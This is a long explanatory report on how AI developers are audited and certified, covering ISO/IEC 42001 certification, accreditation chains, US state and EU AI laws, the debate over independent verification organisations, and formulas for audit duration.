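# Auditing many AI developers against one shared safety standard: inspection effort, interpretation and enforcement

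## How one standard is used to certify many organisations

Auditing against a shared standard means checking many organisations against a single written set of requirements. The practice is well established in manufacturing, food, aviation and information security. A committee writes the requirements, auditors examine each organisation and report whether it meets them, and an organisation that falls short may lose a certificate, a contract or its permission to operate. AI developers have begun to join such arrangements. These developers include the frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable of the day, but most are firms that build, sell or use AI systems on a smaller scale.

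The general name for such checking is conformity assessment. ISO (2020), the International Organization for Standardization, defines it in a vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and adds that the process can also end by demonstrating the opposite. A licensee is any organisation whose certificate, licence or legal permission depends on the outcome. An auditor is the person or body that examines the licensee, and an auditor that also issues certificates is a certification body. (ISO's own texts call the licensee the "client".)

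Every industry uses some form of conformity assessment, according to BSI, the British standards body. Specialists classify these assessments by who carries them out. In first-party assessment, the developer checks itself, for instance through an internal audit team. In second-party assessment, the checking is done by someone with a stake in the result, such as a bank that sends its own staff to examine the vendor of a credit-scoring model. A third party belongs to neither side. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certification bodies, describes certification audits as carried out by an organisation independent of both the client and those who rely on the certificate (ISO, 2015). According to the ISO definition reproduced in the glossary of Gaia-X, the European data-infrastructure project, under *Attestation*, a first party issues a declaration and a third party issues a certification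 or an accreditation, while a second party's statement has no specific name.

### From the standards committee to the licensee

The certification chain starts with the body that writes the standard. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their standards through committees that include national standards bodies. Their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence prepared ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for auditors of AI management systems, while ISO's Committee on Conformity Assessment prepared the vocabulary and the general rulebook for certification bodies. ISO sells copies of its standards but does not certify anyone. ISO/IEC 42006 is 31 pages long and costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025).

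The licensee hires and pays the certification body under a legally enforceable contract. The certification body must tell its clients its fees for the application, the first certification and the following years. These duties come from ISO/IEC 17021-1. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of the standard's clauses word for word in the April 2026 version of its checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, and these clauses do not set the fees.

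An accreditation body, usually one per country, assesses certification bodies and formally recognises those that are competent and impartial. The certification body ordinarily pays for this assessment, so at each level the party being examined pays its examiner. The rules allow this, but they require a certification body to analyse its sources of income, show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, and treat such things as sales commissions for new clients as possible threats to that impartiality.

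Accreditation bodies review certification bodies' documents and observe them at work. On the NABCB form, the certification body lists where its manuals address each clause, and the board's assessors mark each entry yes or no and comment. UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, also sends assessors to observe certification bodies, and in 2025 it was doing so for AI management systems in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies were then close to accreditation and twelve more were in progress. In November 2025, BSI's certification business became the first that UKAS accredited for AI management systems, adding to its accreditation from the Dutch body RvA, according to the company announcement in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). Accreditation bodies check again when the audit rules change. For a recent change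 to the rules on privacy audits, UKAS planned a desk review of each certification body's own gap analysis, with at least 1.75 days of effort and the normal 30-day deadline for correcting faults.

Accreditation bodies evaluate each other through Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced two older associations, IAF and ILAC, on 1 January 2026. Members that pass peer evaluation sign an arrangement to recognise each other's results, so that a certificate issued under Indian accreditation can count in Australia. *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), the organisation's letter to regulators, available on the website of the Australian accreditation body NATA, includes a model clause for laws and purchasing contracts. A government that adopts the clause accepts certificates from any body that a signatory has accredited for the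 relevant standard and scope, and need not assess the auditors itself. Under some proposals for AI, the government would have a larger role and directly recognise the private bodies that check developers, as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

### Products, management systems and claims

ISO lists many things that conformity assessment can examine, from materials and installations to data and people. The three that matter most for AI developers are the product, the management system and the claim.

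A product audit examines the product itself. For an AI model, this could mean running it and measuring how often it gives dangerous help. Bodies that certify products follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17065. ISO (2026) has a new edition of it in final draft. Inspection bodies, which examine products, processes, services or installations against set requirements, follow ISO/IEC 17020. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026), a notice from the American accreditation body ANAB, announced the latest edition of ISO/IEC 17020 in April 2026.

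A management system is the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its work. An auditor of this system checks whether the developer assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them, keeps records and corrects mistakes. This audit and an audit of the model itself can reach different conclusions about the same company, because a developer with an orderly release process may still ship a model with a serious flaw that nobody thought to test for, and a careless developer may ship a harmless one.

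An audit of claims checks what an organisation has said about itself. If a developer states that it tested a model before release to see whether it could help with biological weapons, the auditor has to establish whether the tests took place as described. The auditor does not have to assess the quality of the tests unless the claim covers that too.

In practice the three overlap. An auditor of an AI management system must confirm, among other things, that the developer follows its own policies and procedures, which amounts to checking one class of claims. A product certification body may also take an existing management-system certificate into account. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 provides for this reuse to avoid duplicate testing (ISO, 2025).

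### One certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out what an AI management system must contain. Any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI systems can seek certification against it. Auditors also follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which adds requirements specific to AI. Each certification cycle lasts three years.

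Certification begins with an application. The developer describes the scope it wants certified, its sites, staff, outsourced processes and legal obligations, and names any consultant who helped to build the management system. The certification body checks whether this information is enough to plan an audit, whether both sides understand the requirements in the same way, and whether it has people competent to do the work. It may decline the application, but it must document its reasons and explain them to the applicant.

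Before the audit starts, the certification body must also ask whether the developer intends to withhold anything as confidential. ISO's examples include source code and raw data. If the certification body concludes that it cannot audit properly without the material, it must tell the developer that the audit cannot take place until they agree on access. This may be the most important rule in the document for companies that closely guard their model weights and training methods. Enforcing it costs the certification body money, since it earns nothing from an audit that does not happen.

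Under ISO/IEC 42006, the developer's statement of applicability defines the scope of certification, and so what the audit will cover. The statement lists the controls the developer considers necessary and gives reasons for including or leaving out those in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001. A control is a specific measure, such as a procedure for assessing an AI system's impact on people. The developer therefore sets the scope, and the certification body has to make sure that it includes all significant processes and risks of the AI system. Two companies can be certified to the same standard with quite different statements of applicability.

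Next, the certification body picks a team and sets the length of the audit in audit-days, using a method in an annex to ISO/IEC 42006. An audit-day is eight hours of work by one auditor. A scheme's inspection effort is the total working time spent checking licensees over a period.

Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems. Auditors must also have completed ten audit-days or three full audits in the past five years. A team leader must have gained experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people can have conducted that many when a standard is new, and for up to two years after publication ISO accepts participation in information-security audits instead. One year of AI-related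 work is little preparation for judging a frontier developer's safety testing. The certification body can bring in technical experts, but they work under an auditor's direction and may not act as auditors.

The first audit has two stages. Stage 1 mainly covers documents and readiness. The auditors study the design of the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and write a report warning the developer of weaknesses that could later become formal findings. The certification body reviews the report before going ahead with stage 2, which it can postpone or cancel if the results are poor.

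In stage 2 the auditors interview staff, watch work in progress and read records to check whether the developer has put the system into effect and follows its own rules. They agree the dates with the developer beforehand. They examine only samples, so they may miss problems elsewhere, and at the closing meeting they must tell the developer that sampling leaves some uncertainty. These clauses give no figure for the detection probability, which is the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists.

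Auditors recommend whether to certify an organisation, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the decision to be made by people who did not carry out the audit. This gives some protection against an auditor who has grown friendly with the client. The protection is limited because the decision-makers work for the same certification body as the auditors, and that body collects the fee.

Auditors then carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year until the year of recertification, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. These audits are shorter: the auditors must review the developer's internal audits, complaint handling, response to earlier findings and any changes to the system, but they need not recheck every requirement. In the third year, before the certificate expires, a recertification audit covers the whole system again. It may need a new stage 1 if the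 organisation or its legal setting has changed a great deal.

The inspection probability, meaning the chance that a given licensee is inspected in a given period, is therefore close to one in any year for every certificate holder. This is higher than in schemes where an inspectorate visits only a fraction of licensees. The scheme is weaker between visits, when a developer may release several models. During that time, the scheme relies largely on the developer to report major changes without delay, as its contract requires. The certification body can also make short-notice or unannounced visits to follow up complaints or changes, under conditions it has made known in advance.

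### What happens when an auditor finds a fault

A nonconformity is a finding that a developer does not meet a requirement. The auditor must cite the specific requirement and the evidence, and may not record the nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement. If the developer disagrees with the finding and they cannot resolve the dispute, the auditor records it and refers it to the certification body.

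A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. An auditor would probably grade a developer's failure to ever assess the risks of an AI system already in use as major, while one missing training record would normally be minor. The grade determines how much proof the certification body needs, as the NABCB checklist shows.

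| Point in the cycle | Major nonconformity | Minor nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first certificate | The certification body must verify the correction. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it repeats stage 2. | The certification body must accept the developer's plan for correction. |
| Surveillance audit | The team leader reports the need for a review, and people outside the audit team determine whether the certificate can stand. | The team leader's positive conclusion can be enough. The next audit looks at what the developer did. |
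| Recertification | The developer must correct the fault, and the certification body must verify this, before the certificate expires. | The certification body must accept the developer's plan for correction. |

A developer can hold a valid certificate while known minor faults remain unresolved. If a failure is persistent or serious, the certification body suspends the certificate. If the developer still does not resolve the failure, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

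### Why the auditor may not offer the remedy

An auditor who finds a fault may not suggest its cause or a solution, because auditors who design a fix will eventually have to judge their own work. The developer has to analyse the cause and propose a correction, which the certification body then accepts or rejects. This can seem unhelpful, especially to a small firm that has just paid an expert to study its processes.

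For the same reason, a certification body may not offer management-system consultancy, which includes writing a client's manuals or giving it specific advice on how to build the system. For ISO/IEC 42001 clients, ISO extends the ban beyond AI management systems to those for information security, data protection and risk management. A certification body also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It may teach public courses if the content is generic, and it may point out room for improvement if it doesn't recommend a particular solution.

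If a company related to the certification body has advised a developer, the recognised safeguard is for the body to wait at least two years before certifying that developer's system. The same interval applies to individual auditors who have consulted for the developer. A certification body may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant. It may not outsource audits of AI management systems, although it can contract individual auditors from outside.

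These rules remove the auditor's income from advice, which might otherwise be worth more than the audit fee. The developer still pays that fee and can still move to another certification body when the contract ends.

### What the certificate attests

ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes certification of a management system as demonstrating that the system conforms to specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's own stated policy and objectives, and has been put into effect. A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has therefore shown a third party that its way of managing AI meets the standard within a stated scope. The certificate does not cover the safety, or any other property, of a particular model. An auditor may use the developer's test results as evidence that a testing process exists and operates, but no step in the certification cycle requires the auditor to test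 the model.

For this reason, every certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The developer may not display the certification mark on a product or in any way that suggests the product itself has passed. The certificate does not settle legal questions either. ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes a note that a certification audit of a management system is not a legal compliance audit, and the definition of attestation that Gaia-X reproduces comes with a warning that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself.

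Outsiders can learn only part of what the auditors know. On request, a certification body must say whether a given certificate is valid and which standard and scope it covers, though it may limit its answer in exceptional cases, for example for security reasons. The certificate includes the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. The audit report goes to the developer, and the certification body keeps the findings confidential unless the developer agrees to disclosure or the law requires it.

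## What AI laws and agreements require of developers and auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Laws written for AI developers are recent, and most of them do not require a developer to hire an outside auditor. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lets the European Commission examine the most capable models itself. California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires a yearly third-party audit under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

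Two more Californian laws, signed on 9 September 2026, deal with auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Three weeks later, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment.

| Text | Whom it covers | Standard | Outside check | Highest penalty |
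|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | The Act itself; a Code of Practice offers one way to comply | The Commission may evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The developer's own framework, plus disclosure duties | Independent audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
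| New York RAISE Act | As in Illinois | As in Illinois | No audit duty | As in Illinois |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | State criteria for auditors, still to come | Neither law obliges a developer to undergo an audit | Loss of designation or registration |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | None specified | External auditor or evaluator | None |

### Which developers the laws cover

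The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, use almost the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

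The revenue test keeps the number of audits small. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold must publish a short transparency report with each release and report serious incidents, but it does not need a framework or an audit. A laboratory that belongs to a large group is not exempt, because the group's revenue counts as its own.

The European threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers of less capable general-purpose models mainly have duties on documentation and copyright.

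Far more companies will come under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which depend on what a system does rather than how much computing went into it. These systems typically include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The EU has postponed these duties beyond their original date of August 2026. Once they apply, most providers will assess their own conformity and sign a declaration, which is a first-party assessment. Outside certification bodies, which the Act calls notified bodies, will mainly assess certain biometric systems and AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already need a notified body.

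### Each developer against its own framework

The Illinois Act requires a framework to address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escaping its developer's control.

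But the Act leaves the answers on all ten topics to the developer. It requires the company to describe how it "approaches" them, and the thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer". New York's wording is slightly firmer, since a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics. Neither statute sets the capability level at which a model is too dangerous to release, or the safeguards needed at a given level. Both require the company to explain how it incorporates national and international standards, without naming any.

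Part of the yearly Illinois audit is therefore the same for every company, and part differs. Every auditor checks whether the framework covers the ten topics, whether the company issued the required reports and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were materially misleading. For the rest of the audit, the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own promises. Under ISO's certification scheme, the audit would be partly an audit of a management system and partly an audit of claims.

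Suppose one developer promises outside testing for biological misuse before every release, while a competitor promises to consider such testing where appropriate. Both then release a model without outside testing. The first developer has broken its framework and risks a penalty, but the second probably has not, although the two models may be equally dangerous. If both companies received favourable audit reports, readers would therefore learn little about which one is safer. The arrangement also gives companies that want to limit their legal risk a reason to promise less.

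The Illinois Act offers some protection against this. A developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public could see if the framework had been weakened. Customers, journalists and legislators can object to a weak framework, but the auditor has no common benchmark that would justify failing one that covers all ten topics.

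The auditor does have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover how to gather and report evidence, but not how safe a model should be. California's AB 1405 has a similar clause, which applies only where appropriate industry standards exist. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed an earlier draft of the bill, told a committee that a register without clear standards would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. Legislators later amended the bill, but the objection still applies because the final text contains no technical standard.

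California considered going further in an earlier version of SB 813, which would have set up a state commission. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a draft in which an audit could measure a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law omits both the commission and the standard, and instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

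The EU has come closest to a shared standard. The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models are as broad as the American ones, but a Code of Practice translates them into specific measures. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

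Even under the Code, each company writes its own framework and defines the levels of risk it will accept. But the Commission can find that framework inadequate, whereas an Illinois auditor only has to determine whether the company has substantially complied with the Act. A common text and a regulator that can reject a company's framework make developers somewhat more comparable, though how much more will depend largely on how the Commission uses that power.

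Developers are also working on criteria themselves. OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation and plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the project's aim as letting institutions in different countries rely on each other's work. Such criteria could fill the gap in the Illinois Act if auditors came to regard them as best practice. OpenAI would then be audited against criteria it had helped to write. Companies already sit on ISO committees, but there are so few frontier developers that each would have more influence.

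### Who audits, and what the auditor may see

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm that hires a few specialists could probably qualify. No accreditation body oversees the auditor, and the developer's choice does not need state approval.

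The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Every such company then needs an audit each year, as holders of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate do. The Act does not tie audits to model releases, but developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

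An Illinois auditor has a stronger position on confidential material than an ISO auditor, who can only refuse to proceed. The Act entitles the auditor to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention tests on the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run the model would have to argue that this was reasonably necessary too.

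Illinois also departs from ISO's ban on advice by requiring the auditor's report to include any recommendations for improving the company's compliance. California's AB 1405 goes further and calls for the auditor to describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably correct each deficiency. Such advice makes the report more useful to the developer, but an auditor who returns the next year may have to assess its own suggestions. AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate systems that they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated", but a recommendation in a report would probably not count as design.

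Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with California law must be registered from 2029. To register, the auditor supplies its name, its certifications, a description of at most 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The agency publishes these with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy the law's independence and competence requirements.

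AB 1405 bars a person from auditing a company that employed them in a relevant position during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit.

New York's legislators dropped a third-party audit from the final version of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and receive incident reports and summaries of risk assessments. Large developers will share the office's costs.

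The European Commission can get deeper technical access than any of the American auditors. If a provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The Act sets no interval for these evaluations, so a provider cannot tell from the law how likely one is in a given year.

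Under the Code of Practice, signatories also commit to having qualified external evaluators test their systemic-risk models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception may matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

### Who reads the findings

Illinois requires more disclosure than ISO, whose audits are confidential. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The report must state the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any material deviations from the Act.

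The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes what kind of material it has removed and why. The state can ask for access to the report, but again "with redactions". The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted audit reports, because it exempted those in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, but the Act gives officials no explicit right to obtain them. An Attorney General who sued a developer could presumably seek the full text through the court.

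The other arrangements require less public disclosure. Under AB 1405, an auditor reports to the company it audited, and no one has to publish the report. A designated IVO reports to the state each year on its methods, governance and funding, but need not include its findings on individual developers. Signatories of the European Code give their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Under the White House Accord, the reports go to an independent committee of the company's board.

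### What a violation costs

In Illinois, a developer can face a civil penalty for failing to get the audit done, publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework, or for making a misleading statement. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. New York sets the same maximums and, apart from the audit, the same grounds for a penalty. Enforcement there begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

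A first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, with revenue just above $500 million, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The European maximum for the larger company would be $600 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, and an adverse report may drive away customers, but the American fines alone are unlikely to deter a developer from a profitable release.

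An unfavourable audit does not stop an Illinois developer from operating. The Act penalises a company that fails to have an audit, but an auditor's finding of noncompliance has no automatic effect. The Attorney General would have to prove a violation in court. To operate, the company needs a current disclosure statement giving its address, owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day. A large frontier developer is therefore licensed only in a weak sense, since its permission to operate depends on filing this statement and paying a fee.

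Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model under Article 101 of the AI Act if the provider intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, withholds documents, supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. Under Article 93 it can also require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a recall would cost most developers far more than an Illinois fine.

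Article 99 covers other breaches, including breaches of the postponed high-risk rules, and lets member states set the penalties within common limits. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The limit is €35 million or 7% for practices that the Act bans, and €7.5 million or 1% for supplying incorrect information to an authority or a notified body. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small ones.

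Sanctions under California's new laws apply to the auditors. The state may remove an auditor from the register for violating AB 1405 and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the violation. If the auditor is an accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

### Federal commitments and the bill in Congress

The White House Accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee makes sure the problems are corrected. The Accord lists dangers that include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to technical systems.

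According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the accord does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test or whether anyone must publish the results. A signatory could therefore satisfy the text with a very superficial outside examination. No agency supervises the accord and it carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law.

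The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would write testing requirements for AI models into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote in September 2026. If it passed, developers would probably ask to follow the federal rules instead of state ones. Illinois allows this only if the federal rules include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own, so a federal law that required testing without an audit would not qualify.

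### The dispute over independent verification organisations

The argument for IVOs starts from government's shortage of expertise. Legislators can decide how much risk the public should bear, but they are poorly equipped to choose the tests that reveal it, and any test they wrote into a statute would soon be out of date. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that the government set the outcomes, license private regulators to achieve them and require developers to buy the services of one. These regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would supervise a handful of them instead of every developer.

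Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has promoted a voluntary version. A developer that opts in must obtain certification from a licensed IVO and in return gets partial protection from liability. An IVO whose clients fail to meet the government's outcomes can lose its licence. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" about a model's safety from the political decision about how to respond to them. Fathom also sponsored SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

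The enacted law keeps the independent verification organisations (IVOs) but drops most of the provisions meant to make them effective. By 2028 the state must publish criteria for designating an IVO, covering technical expertise, independence and the handling of conflicts of interest. It must also set up procedures for suspending one, for example over misrepresentation or lapses in cybersecurity. But the law sets no safety outcomes for developers. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to engage an IVO, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence if a model causes harm. This is much weaker than protection from liability, so developers have little reason to opt in. Each IVO also proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for designation, so two IVOs could hold their clients to different tests.

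The best-known objection concerns competition among IVOs. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl points out that developers would choose and pay their own IVO. An IVO that demanded more than the government's minimum would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and would lose clients to them. He expects the surviving IVOs to be fast and cheap.

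Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take the package to another. Governments recognized the agencies, much as they would recognize IVOs. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. He also cites the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who paid a fine of only $745,000. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen did lose its customers after Enron collapsed, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

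He thinks the analogy with building safety also works against IVOs. The buyer of a building wants strict fire inspections because they would suffer in a fire. But some buyers of AI may be content with a lax IVO, since a catastrophic failure would mostly harm other people. They might even see light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

Supporters of IVOs can answer that the government would revoke a lax IVO's licence, but this works only if the government notices the problem in time. If a food certifier passes dirty factories, there will sooner or later be a visible outbreak of illness among the factories' customers. An IVO could pass inadequate safeguards against biological weapons for years with no visible result, because such disasters are rare even when precautions are poor. By then, the stricter IVOs might have left the market. Hadfield and Clark partly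 address this problem by letting the private regulator impose substantial penalties short of dropping the client, which Scholl finds missing from Fathom's version. However, a regulator that depends on its clients would still not be keen to impose those penalties.

SB 813 and the Illinois Act both forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, but whether an auditor gets the next contract can still depend on it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, said she hears evaluators worry about this: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

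Assigning auditors at random would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl replies that it would also end the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators through a common fund, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. If the fund also chose the auditor, auditors would still compete and the fund could reward thorough work, though it would need a way to recognise it. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can check their quality. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff.

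A fund would not affect a developer that stays outside a voluntary scheme, and advocates of audits disagree about whether to make them compulsory. Bauer-Kahan fears that companies will test their models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both may be right, since a compulsory audit against a weak framework encourages companies to do the minimum, and a voluntary one will mostly attract companies that expect to pass.

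California Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend whether developers of the most powerful AI systems should have evaluators embedded in their companies, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. Their report is due in November 2026. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

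## How rulebooks set the amount of inspection

The value of a legally required yearly audit depends heavily on whether the auditor stays for two days or two months. Where the licensee chooses and pays its auditor, both have a reason to agree on a short visit. Older schemes limit this bargaining with formulas that set inspection time based on facts about the licensee, such as its number of staff or its stock of plutonium.

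### From headcount to audit-days

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), one of the two associations that Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced, wrote the formula for the length of ordinary management-system audits. The IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023), usually known as MD 5, binds certification bodies in the three fields named in its title, but not auditors of AI management systems. But the IAF invited other schemes to borrow parts of MD 5, and the method for AI has a similar structure.

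The certification body first works out the "effective number of personnel". This includes everyone on every shift who works within the scope of the certificate, and contractors if the scope covers them. Thirty people who work four hours a day count as fifteen. The certification body may also count fewer people where many do the same repetitive job, such as cleaning or answering calls, as long as it documents its method and treats all its clients alike.

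It then looks up the length of the initial audit, which covers stages 1 and 2 together. The quality table has one column of figures, while the environmental table has four because an oil refinery needs a closer look than a head office of the same size.

| Effective personnel | Quality audit (days) | Environmental audit, high complexity (days) | Environmental audit, limited complexity (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
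| 1–5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 16–25 | 3 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 126–175 | 8 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 1,551–2,025 | 15 | 21 | 8 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 22 | 34 | 14 |

Audit time rises much more slowly than staff numbers. A company of 2,000 people has a hundred times the staff of a company of 20, but its quality audit takes only five times as long. Across the whole table, audit days grow roughly with the cube root of headcount. This makes sense if a large company mostly has more people doing each job and only a few more kinds of job, because the auditor has to understand each process once and then check a sample of the work.

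The figure from the table is a starting point. For a quality audit, the certification body adds time if a failure of the client's product could kill people or cause an economic catastrophe, as with food, medicines, aircraft or nuclear fuel. It can also add time for heavy regulation, unusually complex processes, scattered buildings or the need for interpreters. It can subtract time for reasons such as a mature management system, an existing certificate from the same auditor or a high level of automation. IAF limits total reductions to 30% of the table's figure, so the 2,000-person company gets at least 10.5 days, but it sets no limit on increases.

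Other rules keep certification bodies from cutting audit time. Auditors should normally spend at least 80% of the calculated time with the client, and the rest planning and writing the report elsewhere. Travel does not count toward the calculated time, and a certification body cannot reduce the number of days by scheduling longer ones.

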